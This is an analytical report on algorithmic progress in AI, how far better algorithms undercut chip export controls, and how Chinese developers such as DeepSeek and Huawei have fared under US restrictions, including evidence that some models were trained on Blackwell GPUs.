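*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts inventions by whether their benefit depends on the size of the training run. A compute-independent advance helps about equally in small and large runs, while a compute-dependent one helps little, or even does harm, in small runs but helps much more in large ones. The researchers estimated each gain from published results, then tested five of the seven inventions on versions of GPT-2, an old language model, with about 50 and 110 million parameters. A tested gain below 1 means the model needed more computation with the change than without it.

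| Advance | Class | Gain from published results | Tested, 50 million | Tested, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | – | – |
| Sparse experts | Dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention, which relates each token to only some of the earlier ones | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention, which shrinks the KV cache | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
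| Rotary embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention, which moves less data during attention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

The biggest gains are all in the compute-dependent group, which agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' findings. But Gundlach and colleagues treat sparse experts as a constant factor of 2, while Sanderson and colleagues consider them compute-dependent, with a factor of at least 7.

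The tests support the classification only weakly. Sparse attention and multi-query attention did less harm in the larger model, but neither showed a benefit. The three methods classed as compute-independent together gained a factor of 3.5 in the small model but only 1.8 in the larger one, so their benefit was not very independent of scale. Two sizes are too few to show whether that decline would continue. Each run also lasted only 50,000 steps, while full training takes about 600,000. Some of the results are also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the unmodified version, which should mean a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition, but the paper reports 0.96.

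Still, layer normalisation and rotary embeddings helped at both sizes. A developer that can't get more chips can therefore keep improving its models, though these experiments suggest that such methods yield gains of a few times, not thousands of times.

### How much comes from better data

The experiments described so far kept the training data fixed. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han, varied both the data and the training recipe. They combined publicly known recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained small models on the combinations using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, developers were filtering far larger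 parts of the web with classifiers trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

With the newest data and the newest recipe together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is well short of 44-fold, the product of the separate gains (12-fold and 3.7-fold), so these gains overlap too. According to the essay, careful filtering may matter less for large models, which need a lot of text and have room for mediocre text. The tests were also mostly simple multiple-choice questions. Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of the progress. These results are the best experimental support for that view so far, though only for small models.

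The table applies the estimates to the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model from the start of this section. The ranges aren't all the same kind of interval.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Public recipes and data in small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | – | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
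| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.5–64 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, judged by benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Scher's overall guess | Catching up | 20 | 2–200 | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

After three years, the central estimates differ by a factor of about 2,000, so it is hard to say how soon a legal threshold stated in FLOP would need lowering, as *The Closing Window* (2026) expects it will. The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. None of them captures post-training well, because developers publish little about the computation they use for it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved results on some benchmarks as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have. In the same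 article, Ho's best guess is that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for training as a whole tenfold each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times.

Better algorithms also make finished models cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Among open models, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed, better algorithms accounted for about a threefold fall a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for the threefold figure.

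### Distillation, sparse experts and lower precision

Three techniques behind recent gains make different demands on the people who use them.

| Technique | What it saves | Needs an earlier large training run | Needs particular hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Computation to train the smaller model | Yes | No |
| Sparse experts | Operations per token | No | Plenty of memory and fast links between chips |
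| Lower precision | Time, energy and memory per operation | No | Circuits for the short format, if the arithmetic is to run faster |

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation. That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if only the student's training is counted. But if the teacher took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the student 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, producing the student took 1.03 × 10<sup>26</sup> in total. A company that can train only up to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP can't use distillation to get past the limits of its own teachers, so it needs access to somebody else's. The owner may refuse, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. Scher counts distilled models because followers do use them. Ho and colleagues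 leave them out of their main estimate where they can, though Scher notes that including them gave similar results.

Sparse experts, the design used in DeepSeek-V3, don't depend on an earlier model. Sanderson and colleagues cite a 16-billion-parameter model of this type that matched Llama 2 7B, which doesn't use sparse experts, with 40% of the computation. The operator still has to keep all 16 billion parameters in memory, and larger models of this type also need fast links between chips. The technique therefore reduces the arithmetic that TPP measures but increases the need for memory and links, which TPP leaves out.

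Estimates in FLOP don't capture the benefit of lower precision, because a 4-bit multiplication counts as one operation, just like a 16-bit one. The benefit depends on the chip. An Nvidia A40 or H200 lacks circuits for 4-bit floating-point numbers, so 4-bit weights save memory on these chips but don't speed up the arithmetic.

FlashAttention is tied to the hardware in a similar way. It splits the attention calculation into pieces small enough to fit in a GPU's fast SRAM, so fewer intermediate results move to and from the slower main memory. In Sanderson and colleagues' larger model, this cut training time from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the FLOP used. A chip with a different memory layout would need its own version of FlashAttention and might gain less from it.

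## Whether algorithmic progress defeats hardware restrictions

Critics of chip restrictions argue that better algorithms will eventually make them useless. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers need less computation each year to reach a given capability.
2. A restricted developer keeps some computing power.
3. It can use the better algorithms too.
4. Sooner or later, the computation needed falls to an amount it has.

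The reasoning holds as long as the first trend continues, but the conclusion applies only to a fixed level of capability. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) points out that how much this matters depends on whether a government cares about absolute or relative capability. A government that wants to keep a rival from ever having a model that can help design a biological weapon has failed once the rival trains one, but a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead can tolerate a rival that reaches last year's level.

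### How long the delay lasts

Suppose a leader has ten times the computing power of a restricted follower, and both use the same algorithms. The leader's effective compute for its largest model is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today, and the follower's is 10<sup>25</sup>. If both figures triple every year, the follower reaches 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> after one year and 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two, and passes 10<sup>26</sup> soon afterwards.

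```
delay = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

threefold growth:  ln 10 ÷ ln 3  = 2.1 years
tenfold growth:    ln 10 ÷ ln 10 = 1 year
```

The threefold rate is close to the widely quoted estimates of algorithmic progress in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Tenfold is roughly the total when growth in computing power is included. At 1.57-fold, the slowest estimate in the previous section, the delay would be 5.1 years.

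Faster algorithmic progress shortens the follower's delay but doesn't reduce the lead. When the follower reaches 10<sup>26</sup>, the leader has 10<sup>27</sup>, which is still ten times the computation. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, that is worth about 0.39 points (0.168 × ln 10), a little over a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

This assumes the follower adds computing power as fast as the leader, which export controls make harder. The table uses the growth rates in *From AGI to ASI*, where each year the leader's computing power grows 3.75-fold and everyone's algorithms improve threefold.

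| Yearly growth in the follower's computing power | Delay in matching the leader's model of today | Delay in matching the leader's model of three years from now |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75-fold, like the leader's | 1.0 year | 1.0 year |
| Twofold | 1.3 years | 2.3 years |
| None | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |

In the last row, the follower matches today's best model in about two years without buying another chip, as the critics predict. But it needs almost nine years from now to match the model that the leader will train three years from now. Freezing a rival's computing power would therefore do little to keep a fixed capability from it, but the leader's advantage would grow every year.

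### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe both results with one formula:

```
performance = f_a(f_h(investment))
```

The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves with better chips, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. Either improvement lowers the cost of a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and raises the performance a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had defined the same two effects for training data.

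The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year. But the companies with the biggest budgets benefit from the same improvements. In Pilz and colleagues' model, a large developer reaches a new capability first, followed by a smaller company and finally an individual. By then, the large developer has newer capabilities that nobody else has.

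Dangerous capabilities would probably spread in the same order, so a restriction gives governments time between the first appearance of a capability and its wide availability. Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to use that time to test their models, share what they find with governments and build defences, such as tools that find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. They doubt this would work in every case. For example, a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one.

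Some dangerous models may also need little computation from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A single H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit rating could do that in three days. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could help someone make a weapon. No practical limit on chips would stop a developer from training a model of that size.

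A lead is also worth less when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader with ten times the computing power would gain almost nothing on that task. But in trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, even a small lead can be valuable.

The basic model assumes constant budgets, equal access to improvements and no use of other people's models. The first two assumptions probably understate the lead. Leading developers have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their algorithms secret. Some, like Google, also have custom chips that cost them less than outsiders pay. The third overstates it. If a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them, others can have the capability immediately, whatever their training budget. Kimi K3's weights, at about 1,400 gigabytes,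 fit on one ordinary hard drive.

### Who gains more from better algorithms

Adding secrecy to the delay formula lengthens the delay. If each algorithmic improvement reaches the follower a year late and algorithms are the only source of growth, the delay rises from 2.1 years to 3.1. If algorithms account for a factor of three in total growth of tenfold, the same secrecy raises the delay from one year to about a year and a half.

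A follower can also catch up faster than the formula predicts, but only with an advantage that the leader doesn't share. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could catch up. It could invent better algorithms, but the leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. It could also copy the leaders' methods, sometimes quickly. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy the follower too, especially if it publishes its work.

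Training on the leaders' outputs is the most promising option, because it helps the follower much more than the leaders. Epoch AI guesses, without much confidence, that this could narrow a tenfold gap severalfold but not close it. If the gap shrank to threefold, the delay would fall from 2.1 years to one, assuming threefold annual growth. But small models trained this way are much less capable than the original. On a science test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%.

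The leader also gains more from improvements that depend on scale, such as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a very small training run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have reduced the computation needed only 20-fold, while Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser chips, would have given a 32-fold gain. The innovations that mattered most in DeepSeek-V3 also work best at scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

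Suppose new algorithms triple efficiency each year at the leader's scale but only double it at the follower's. If the follower starts with a tenfold gap in effective compute, it needs 3.3 years to match the leader's current model, instead of the 2.1 it would need if its efficiency also tripled, and the gap grows by half every year. Sanderson and colleagues are right that some methods help at any scale, so even perfectly enforced controls wouldn't stop progress. But the critics need more than that to show that a restricted developer can keep up with an unrestricted one.

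### Whether research needs the chips too

Testing new algorithms takes computing power, so a hardware restriction might slow the algorithmic progress that is supposed to defeat it. Hampton gives the example of a Chinese laboratory that was working on techniques like those behind OpenAI's video generator Sora but had only enough computing power for clips of a few seconds.

Nobody has measured well how much a shortage of computing power slows algorithmic progress. One rough judgement is that, with the same researchers, the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of computing power. A fivefold cut in computing power would then slow progress by a factor of about 2.2 (√5). If AI systems did all the research, the slowdown might rise to about 3.5-fold, because fewer chips would also mean fewer AI researchers.

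The slowdown matters only if the follower depends on its own research. A follower with a fifth of the leader's computing power and free access to everyone's algorithms matches today's leading model in 1.5 years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If it can use only its own discoveries and makes them half as fast, it needs 2.9 years.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 inventions behind the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computation used in the original papers. Nine of the inventions needed almost none, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics. Researchers limited to eight H100s could still have made about half the inventions for which Barnett had hardware figures. A limit on total operations equal to the computation that trained GPT-2 would also have allowed about half.

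Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. The remote-access threshold of 12 million TPP allows about 757 H100s, almost a hundred times his eight-chip limit. The experiments behind the transformer, the most important invention in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, needed only 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100 could now repeat them in little more than a day.

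Barnett's totals, however, include published experiments but not the failed ones that came before them, and they often miss later tests on larger models. They also exclude inventions that companies kept secret and all post-training methods. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some inventions may look useless in small runs and show their value only in large ones, so a developer without enough chips might discard a good idea.

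Research has also come to require more computation. Among inventions that needed a significant amount, the requirement grew 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median invention in 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, more than the US threshold allows. Researchers with fewer chips would probably adapt by running smaller experiments and stopping bad ones earlier.

Barnett's findings are compatible with a substantial slowdown. A restricted company may be able to run almost any single experiment, but not as many experiments as it could without the restrictions. According to Epoch AI, AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't freed them from doing their own research.

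If better AI models sped up algorithmic research enough, progress could keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that this would require each one-point gain on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. It roughly estimates the actual figure at 9%, though there are signs that the figure is rising. Even above 15%, the leader would have better models and more chips to run them on, so the follower might reach a given level of capability sooner while falling further behind.

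### Running the finished model

A developer also needs chips to run a model after training it. At the 26 users per H20 calculated earlier, serving Llama 3.3 70B to a million people at once takes about 38,500 chips, although one chip is enough for someone who wants to misuse the model.

A shortage of chips can therefore limit how many workers, customers or soldiers in a country use AI, even after its developers have matched a foreign model. It does much less to constrain a single attacker. Hampton similarly argues that scarce inference capacity makes a model less practical to spread but doesn't prevent anyone from developing it. He adds that many algorithmic improvements save computation in training by using more during inference. These methods help a follower match a model's performance but make the model more expensive to serve to millions of people.

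The number of model copies a developer can run also matters for defence. Pilz and colleagues note that a leader with more chips can run more copies of its model, for example to search for security flaws, even when a follower's model is just as good.

### The sceptics' case

The best-documented case for the sceptics is Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese technology company Tencent released in November 2024. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examined how it was trained. According to its documentation, Tencent used H20s, which Nvidia could then sell to China without a licence. The training code was consistent with this. It used Nvidia's communication software, which rules out AMD chips. It also used a 16-bit number format that older Nvidia GPUs lack, and direct links that Nvidia supports only on data-centre GPUs.

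Tencent's model used sparse experts. For training, Tencent split the model and the intermediate data among many GPUs, which exchanged data directly instead of through the CPU. The H20's large memory also helped. The resulting model competed with leading open models of the time, including Llama 3.1. Gupta and colleagues argue that software let Tencent get around the TPP limit, and that lowering the limit would only lead Nvidia to design another chip just below the new limit. They also expect Chinese companies to keep stockpiling and smuggling chips.

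Software can undo a restriction on the chip itself. Nvidia had used its drivers to stop RTX 4090 gaming GPUs from exchanging data directly. In 2024, the start-up Tiny Corp. published modified drivers that removed the block.

Tencent's Hunyuan-Large shows that developers could train a good model on legal chips. The restriction may still have held Tencent back, because nobody knows what it would have built with the same number of H100s. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its TPP is only 15% as high. American companies can use all of Tencent's techniques too, so the techniques alone don't close the gap.

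*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, argues more broadly that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint because smuggling is widespread, developers get more from each chip, and countries also compete over how quickly people adopt AI. Smaller models that don't need the most advanced chips can still be valuable for particular jobs.

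The Chatham House comment accepts that export controls have reduced Chinese companies' computing resources. It recommends combining them with compute thresholds, restrictions on how people can query advanced models, and identity checks on cloud customers, all coordinated among allies. Several of these measures also depend on control over computing power, so the comment argues against relying on export controls alone, not against hardware-based controls in general.

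### The defenders' case

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that scale will decide the competition. (AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, and the paper cites expert estimates that a single leading model could need millions by 2030. In such a race, export controls can matter even if some chips get through, as long as they make it too hard for a rival to assemble enough of them.

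Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The projection, made before the US government interrupted H20 sales, included 1.9 million export chips such as the H20 for 2024 and 2025. He considers the national totals less important than whether China can give one company enough chips for a leading model. He thinks China can do this in the short term by combining smuggled GPUs, export chips and domestic chips in clusters of 100,000 or more, but he expects this approach to fail when a leading model requires millions of chips.

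This argument's weak point is its forecast of how much computation a leading model will require. CSIS notes that today's enormous requirements come from the transformer, which suited the available GPUs. A Chinese company could find a design that needs far less computation, and American companies might not learn of it for a year or two. CSIS treats this as the main danger to the strategy but gives no evidence that such a design is close.

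Both sides could accept the delay formula, but they disagree about which models matter. The sceptics think that models below the frontier are already useful or dangerous enough to matter. The computation needed for a given capability falls every year, so if they are right, a restriction only causes a delay. CSIS assumes that the decisive advantage will go to whoever builds the most capable model, and the computation behind that model has been rising. On that assumption, a restriction becomes more effective as training runs grow, unless someone finds a way to build the leading model with much less computation.

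### What this means for thresholds

As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold in training FLOP stops covering the capability it was chosen for. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will take 10<sup>23</sup> in 6.3 years. If it improves tenfold a year, the same reduction will take three years. A server with eight H100s, running at 40% of its 16-bit rating, can do about 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a year.

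Regulators can keep covering the same capability by lowering the threshold, but each reduction brings more companies and universities under the rules. Eventually regulators would have to monitor individual servers. A threshold for a dangerous capability is therefore useful for a limited time, even if regulators revise it perfectly.

If regulators want to cover only the leading developers, they have to raise the threshold as budgets grow, or more and more ordinary models will exceed it. Developers below the new threshold will still get better models every year, so raising it makes sense only if the main risks come from the most capable models.

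BIS faces the same choice with its limits on chips. If it kept the TPP limit of 21,000 for the H200-class terms, legal chips would fall further behind Nvidia's best, but Chinese developers could still train better models on them as algorithms improved. If it raised the limit along with chip performance, the follower would be closer to the first row of the delay table, where a follower with a tenfold gap is about a year behind.

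To decide when to revise a limit, officials need to know what developers can do with the chips it allows. Gupta and colleagues suggest choosing specific harmful uses, keeping up-to-date tests for them, and training models on restricted hardware to see how well they score. This would cost money, and a government team might not match the best foreign engineers. But officials could test the capability directly instead of relying on estimates of algorithmic progress, which differ widely.

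## What happened in China under chip restrictions

China is the closest thing to a real test of these arguments, because its developers have worked under US chip restrictions since October 2022. It is a poor test, though, because there is no unrestricted China to compare it with. OpenAI also released ChatGPT only a month after the first rules, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues note in *Beyond DeepSeek*. Spending on AI would have risen sharply anyway, so comparing China before and after 2022 mixes the effect of the rules with that of the AI boom.

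The restrictions also kept changing, and they never cut China off. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 for about a year and the H20 until April 2025. In 2024, about a million Nvidia GPUs reached China legally, while Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the memory rule took effect. Huawei also got roughly $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. Smugglers brought in more chips, and other companies rented chips abroad. China's record therefore shows only what developers can do with fewer and weaker chips.

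### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million price

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024. It reported training the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which had the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. Several of V3's methods deal with limits of the H800 or of DeepSeek's budget.

| Limit | DeepSeek's response |
|---|---|
| Links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900 | Send each token to experts on at most four servers, and exchange data while the arithmetic continues |
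| Communication competes with arithmetic for the chip's attention | Reserve 20 of the 132 streaming multiprocessors for communication |
| 80 gigabytes of memory per chip | Store a compressed version of the KV cache |
| A small number of chips | Use sparse experts, and do most multiplications with 8-bit numbers |

The first two measures took up about 15% of each chip's processors, which an H100 owner might have used for arithmetic. The last two would help anyone, including H100 owners. V3 is therefore good evidence that software can make up for slow links, but not that it can make up for a lack of arithmetic capacity, because the H800 had plenty.

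V3 became famous for its low cost. DeepSeek put it at $5.58 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. That covers only the final training run, which would have taken 2,048 chips about 57 days. DeepSeek disclosed that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost $61 million, eleven times the stated cost of the run. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had also built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the restrictions began.

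An even lower figure, $294,000, circulated for R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model of January 2025. The Russian technology site CNews repeats it in *Невзирая на санкции и запреты* (2026). The figure covers only the extra training that turned V3 into R1 and excludes the cost of V3 itself.

### V4, and the difference between running and training on Huawei chips

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. According to NVIDIA, a new form of attention cuts the computation per token by 73% and the KV cache by 90% compared with DeepSeek-V3.2. A long conversation that needed 10 gigabytes of cache would now need 1, so a chip could hold ten times as many such conversations in the same space. This helps most where memory is scarce, as it is in China.

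Huawei showed V4 running on its Ascend chips on the day of release, as SemiAnalysis noted in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*. In October, SemiAnalysis covered DeepSeek's support for Ascend together with a newer model, V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's V4 report also describes tests of its method for spreading experts across chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, with speed gains of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference. (That passage comes from a forum comment by nsoonhui, who hadn't checked it.)

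All of this concerns inference, which is much easier to move to a new chip than training is. One copy of V4-Pro fits on a few dozen chips, and if a chip fails, the operator restarts that copy. A large training run has thousands of chips working in step for weeks, so one faulty chip or slow link can hold up all the others. Small arithmetic errors can also build up until the run fails.

DeepSeek tried to train R2, its planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a single training run, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Press reports in June 2025 attributed R2's delay to a shortage of Nvidia chips, according to CNews. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that DeepSeek now plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main platform for training V5 in 2027.

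Other companies say they have already trained models on Chinese chips. The speech technology company iFLYTEK announced the first language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware in January 2024, and Huawei has trained its own models, but on only several thousand chips at a time. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices Are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* checked the 4,000 most-downloaded open models in May 2026 and found that Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory on record as having used Huawei's Ascend chips. The largest claim comes from the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, large-scale training without Nvidia is already possible in China, though not necessarily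 cheap.

### The claim that recent Chinese models used Blackwell chips

In February 2026, a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell GPUs, probably in Inner Mongolia, according to Deccan Herald's *China’s DeepSeek Trains AI on Nvidia Blackwell Chip Despite US Export Ban*. The US bans exports of those chips to China. The official offered no evidence for the claim, but in November, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small group called Unemployment Labs, published some.

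DePue's method relies on the random numbers that a developer puts into a model's weights before training. Software divides the work of filling them in among the GPU's threads, and the number of threads depends on the chip. In his simplified example, the first of 48 threads fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, it fills positions 1, 41 and 81 instead, so the same random sequence ends up in different places. Training overwrites most of these values, but some survive, such as those for symbols that never occurred in the training text.

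Hopper and Blackwell GPUs both run 2,048 threads on each streaming multiprocessor, but they differ in how many multiprocessors they have.

| Chips | Streaming multiprocessors | Threads | Models that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H800, H200) | 132 | 270,336 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| B200 or B300 | 148 | 303,104 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 |
| GB200 or GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, Ling-3.1-flash |

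DePue then tried to reproduce the surviving values on real chips. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that a B300 exactly matched 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash and an H100 matched V3's rows, but neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows. DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer each time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

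This is strong evidence about which chips created the starting weights, but weaker evidence about which chips were used for training, since a company could create the weights on one machine and train them on another. An AMD MI300X with some of its processors switched off can also produce the same patterns. DePue ruled out that explanation only for V4-Flash, though it seems an odd thing for a developer to do. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he hasn't named them. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs by mid-November, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*.

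Even if the models were trained on Blackwell chips, the companies may not have broken any law. Tom's Hardware, reporting on DePue's findings, notes that Chinese companies could apparently rent such chips abroad legally. The November rule on remote access took effect a week after DePue's report. DePue writes that the findings "do not establish where the chips were located" (quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*).

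DePue also estimated, with little confidence, that Kimi K3 and V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwell GPUs for two or three months, in clusters worth $200 million to $300 million. Those dollar figures are the price of buying the chips, so they aren't comparable with V3's $5.6 million, which is the cost of renting chips for a single run.

The coverage The Vanguard reviewed included no reply from any of the four developers. China's foreign ministry credited the country's technical progress to its own innovation and open cooperation, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet, but it was answering questions about alleged spying at Nvidia. The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia calls report of China’s DeepSeek using banned Blackwell chips ‘far-fetched’* covers Nvidia's December 2025 response to an earlier report of smuggled chips at DeepSeek. That response concerned sham data centres that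 smugglers had supposedly taken apart and rebuilt elsewhere, and it doesn't rule out rental.

The fingerprints suggest that the restrictions have not fully blocked access to Nvidia's chips, and that China's best-known developers still wanted the newest ones in 2026 and had not found Huawei's sufficient. The newest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun and Zhipu still carry Hopper patterns.

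### Huawei's Ascend as a substitute

Ascend is Huawei's family of purpose-built accelerators, and Chinese developers use it mainly because they can't get enough Nvidia GPUs. Earlier Ascend chips saved silicon by applying each instruction to a whole block of numbers, which made them hard to program and incompatible with code written for Nvidia. The Ascend 950 adds hardware for the threads that CUDA programmers are used to. Huawei used scarce silicon for this even though the new chip is smaller than the old one, so it evidently considers the added flexibility worth the space.

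The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the chips Huawei is making in 2026.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Probable source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 0.76 | 3,200 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 0.5 | 1,600 | Chinese memory slower than HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 0.5 | 4,000 | Chinese HBM for 240,000 units, smuggled HBM for 80,000 | 320,000 |

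Huawei has responded to export controls by dividing inference between two chips, in line with the roofline model. It sells the 950PR for prefill, which needs little memory bandwidth, and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which can handle decode. The 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026 has 96 gigabytes of memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, the same as the H20, and 3.4 times the H20's 8-bit speed. On paper, it therefore outperforms the H20, which Nvidia designed for China. Like the H20, it could also generate text for a single user slightly faster than an H100.

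Ascend does far worse against Nvidia's current chips. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 at 4-bit arithmetic. If the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 delivers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar and the same bandwidth per dollar.

### What limits Huawei

Memory is currently the tightest limit on China's AI chip production. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China's stockpile of foreign HBM will probably run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's. The next table breaks down that smaller output.

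| Nvidia's lead over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power (the two multiplied) | about 200 times | about 100 times |

By 2028, China's memory shortage eases, but the weakness of each chip, which comes largely from manufacturing, matters more. SMIC, China's leading foundry, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process Nvidia will use for Rubin fits 224 million. Blablová and Rahman estimate that under 50% of SMIC's chips worked in 2025, compared with 90% at TSMC. Large chips are more likely to contain a defect, which probably explains why Huawei shrank its two logic dies from about 665 square millimetres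 each in the 910C to about 400 in the 950.

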